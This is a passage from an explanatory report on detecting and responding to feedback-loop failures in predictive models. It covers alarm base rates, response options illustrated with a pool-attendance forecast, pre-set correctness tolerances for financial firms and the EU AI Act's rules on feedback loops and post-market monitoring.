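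Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if real transitions are rare. Suppose a real transition follows within three months in 5% of cases. The detector catches 80% of these and raises a false alarm in 10% of the others. In 1,000 cases, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition follows | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No transition | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

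Only 40 of the 135 alarms are true, or about 30%. Catching every transition would raise that share to 34%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 2% would raise it to 68%. If transitions followed in 1% of cases instead of 5%, only about 7% of alarms would be true.

Testing a detector only on systems that collapsed shows how often an alarm precedes a collapse, but a decision maker needs to know how often a collapse follows an alarm. Du Plessis and colleagues call confusing the two the prosecutor's fallacy. Working out the second rate requires a base rate, and nobody has a good one for self-caused failure. The known cases are mostly famous disasters, and no one has counted the models that influenced their environment without coming to harm. A warning also needs a time limit, because no observation can disprove a warning that failure will happen eventually.

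A 30% chance may still be enough reason to act. If a transition would cost $1 million and a response would prevent it, the response is worth up to about $300,000 after an alarm. Without an alarm, the risk is 10 in 865, and the response is worth up to about $12,000. The alarm therefore affects the decision only for responses that cost between about $12,000 and $300,000. Cheaper responses are worth making even without an alarm, and more expensive ones need stronger evidence than this alarm provides.

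A second check can supply that evidence. If another detector had the same error rates but its errors were independent of the first detector's, it would confirm 32 of the 40 true alarms and nine or ten of the 95 false ones, so 77% of the confirmed alarms would be true. Two statistics calculated from the same forecast errors are far from independent. A comparison with a holdout group comes closer to independence because it uses cases in which nobody acted on the predictions.

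**Alarms that people act on.** Such a warning is a performative prediction. If people respond to all 135 alarms and prevent all 40 transitions, the records will contain 135 alarms that no transition followed and ten transitions that had no alarm, so a detector that worked will look worthless. Du Plessis and colleagues note that acting on a warning can change the signals the warning system relies on. They also mention that in finance, knowing that a transition is coming can cause harm before it happens. A bank that publicly announced a high risk of a run would probably start one.

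### Whether there is time to respond

Du Plessis and colleagues divide the delay after a warning into the time needed to reach a decision and the time before the action takes effect. The total usually has to be shorter than the time left before a transition for the action to prevent it. Suppose the pool's managers learn that it is eight weeks from its threshold. If they take four weeks to agree on new software and the supplier takes six weeks to install it, they will be two weeks late. Setting the existing software to stop updating the forecast would take a day.

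A late warning can still be useful in some systems. Du Plessis and colleagues describe "safe overshoots", in which a system crosses a threshold but conditions reverse quickly enough to prevent the transition. Two weeks after the pool crosses its threshold, k is only 1.025, so disturbances grow by 2.5% a week and the pool can still correct the problem. The bank can't, because ordinary withdrawals would have to fall far below their earlier level to end the panic.

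In some systems, a warning would come too late for a committee to act on, and only a machine such as an automatic switch could respond in time. When Sevinchan and colleagues ran TipPFN on measurements from before a power-grid blackout, it indicated instability two minutes before the failure became apparent.

### Choosing a response

An organisation can investigate, freeze retraining, rely less on the predictions, fall back on a simpler rule or on people, or redesign the model. The pool again shows how differently some of these work. Suppose k is 1.1, and this week the pool forecast 440 visitors and got 416. Leaving out chance events, the following weeks would look like this:

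| Response | Error next week | Error in week ten | Attendance in week ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep retraining as before | 26 | 62 | 396 |
| Freeze the forecast at 440 | 24 | 24 | 416 |
| Persuade some people to ignore it, so that 72% follow it instead of 88% | 110 | 42 | 454 |
| Stop publishing it and expect 900 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Forecast the average of the last forecast and the last attendance | 1 | 0 | 429 |

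**Investigating** changes nothing in the table, but it takes little effort, and the other choices depend on whether the model or something outside it caused the shift. The main argument against investigating first is that harm may continue in the meantime, so it makes sense to pair the investigation with a step that is easy to undo.

Freezing retraining is usually that step. It stops a model from learning from outcomes that its own predictions changed, whether staff prevented those outcomes or caused them. It takes little time and leaves the current predictions in place. But a frozen model becomes outdated, as the admission model in Perth did. Freezing also doesn't stop people from exploiting the current version.

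**Relying less on the predictions** reduces the feedback itself. A lender might let the model decide only small loans, or funds might limit how much money follows one strategy. At the pool, this makes the errors worse at first because the latest forecast was suited to a larger number of followers, so anyone who judged the change after a week would reverse it. In a hospital, it could also bring back the deaths that the warnings were preventing, so the hospital should first check that the failure is real.

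Falling back on a simpler rule or on people works even if nobody understands what went wrong, as long as the simpler rule doesn't contain the same feedback. "Expect as many people as last week" is a simple rule, but it causes the pool's problem. Withdrawing the forecast makes attendance perfectly predictable at 900, but it more than doubles the crowd that people were trying to avoid. If many organisations abandon the same model on the same day, they could also disturb a market.

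Of these measures, only redesigning the model can remove the cause and keep the benefit. For the pool, that just means averaging two numbers. Other models may need conditional forecasts or records of what staff did, which can take months, so a quicker measure usually has to come first.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

People are more likely to act on a warning if they agreed beforehand what would count as one. Shelby (2026) proposes in *The AI Resilience Gap* that banks and other financial firms do this. British regulators already require such firms to set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, the most disruption they could tolerate. Firms often express it as a length of time, such as four hours of downtime for a payment system.

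Shelby argues that this misses the typical failure of an AI system, "silent degradation". A credit model applied to a new kind of customer still scores every application on time, so the service looks healthy while its decisions get worse. Shelby proposes adding a tolerance for correctness. The firm would decide in advance how inaccurate a model may become before it counts as failed, and monitor the model's inputs and outputs to detect when it reaches that level.

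For the chain of 200 shops, 40 of which don't see the forecasts, a set of thresholds might look like this:

| If | Then |
|---|---|
| The running total of excess errors passes 6 | Investigate within a week |
| Errors differ by more than 1.5 products between the shops that use the forecasts and the holdout shops | Freeze retraining |
| Shops that use the forecasts have clearly more shortages than the holdout shops | Go back to a fixed reorder level |

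A difference of 1.5 is three times what chance would typically produce between these groups. The last threshold is based on shortages rather than errors so that successful prevention doesn't trigger it.

Shelby pays most attention to fallbacks. A plan to return to human decisions is a safeguard only if the firm still has enough people with the right skills and they regularly practise working without the AI. Shelby calls the fallback "fictional" if the firm has closed the department that used to do the work.

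A firm deciding where to spend effort would sort its AI systems by how critical they are and how easily it could replace them. A customer-service assistant backed by a staffed call centre is critical but replaceable. A model that checks payments for signs of crime belongs in the most dangerous group, critical and hard to replace, if the firm has scrapped the rules it used before. A system can move into another group without anyone deciding that it should. For example, the assistant becomes harder to replace if it works so well that the firm gradually cuts the call centre's staff.

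The proposal is sensible, but Shelby reports no trial of it. It is also harder to apply to a model rented from another company, which may change the model without notice. The proposal attributes declining accuracy to these changes and to new kinds of input, not to the model's own influence. A firm that set a single tolerance for measured accuracy could therefore shut down a model that was preventing harm. The comparison with a holdout group would protect against that mistake.

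### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has an explicit rule on feedback loops in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15*. The rule applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess credit or job applicants, if they continue to learn after release. Developers must prevent possibly biased outputs from affecting the system's later inputs, or reduce that risk as far as they can. They must also take measures against any loops that remain.

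This rule doesn't cover the whole problem. It concerns outputs that may be biased, but a hospital's correct warnings can spoil its future data just as thoroughly. It also covers only systems that keep learning, so it would exclude a frozen model that changes people's behaviour. It is unclear whether the rule would cover a model that developers retrain and re-release once a year.

A broader clause in the same article may fill part of the gap. It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors in the system or its environment, particularly those caused by interaction with people or other systems. The article suggests backup plans as one way to achieve this. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats feedback loops as one source of distribution shift, which would make them a general robustness issue.

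The Act also requires the company that provides a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*. Where relevant, the company must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which could reveal several forecasters adding to each other's influence. The article doesn't require a holdout group, or any other comparison that could separate the model's effects from outside changes, so a company could record a fall in accuracy that it can't explain and still comply. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, and it could still ask for such comparisons there.

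None of the high-risk rules apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force six days earlier, postponed them. National Law Review reports that the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education and credit. For systems built into products such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry. Financial firms have less time because, as Shelby points out, British and European rules on keeping services running already apply to the AI systems those services depend on.

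Many existing models may escape the high-risk rules for longer. The amendment, published on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, exempts systems already in use before the rules apply unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private lender's older credit model could stay exempt indefinitely, even if its customers have long known how to raise their scores.
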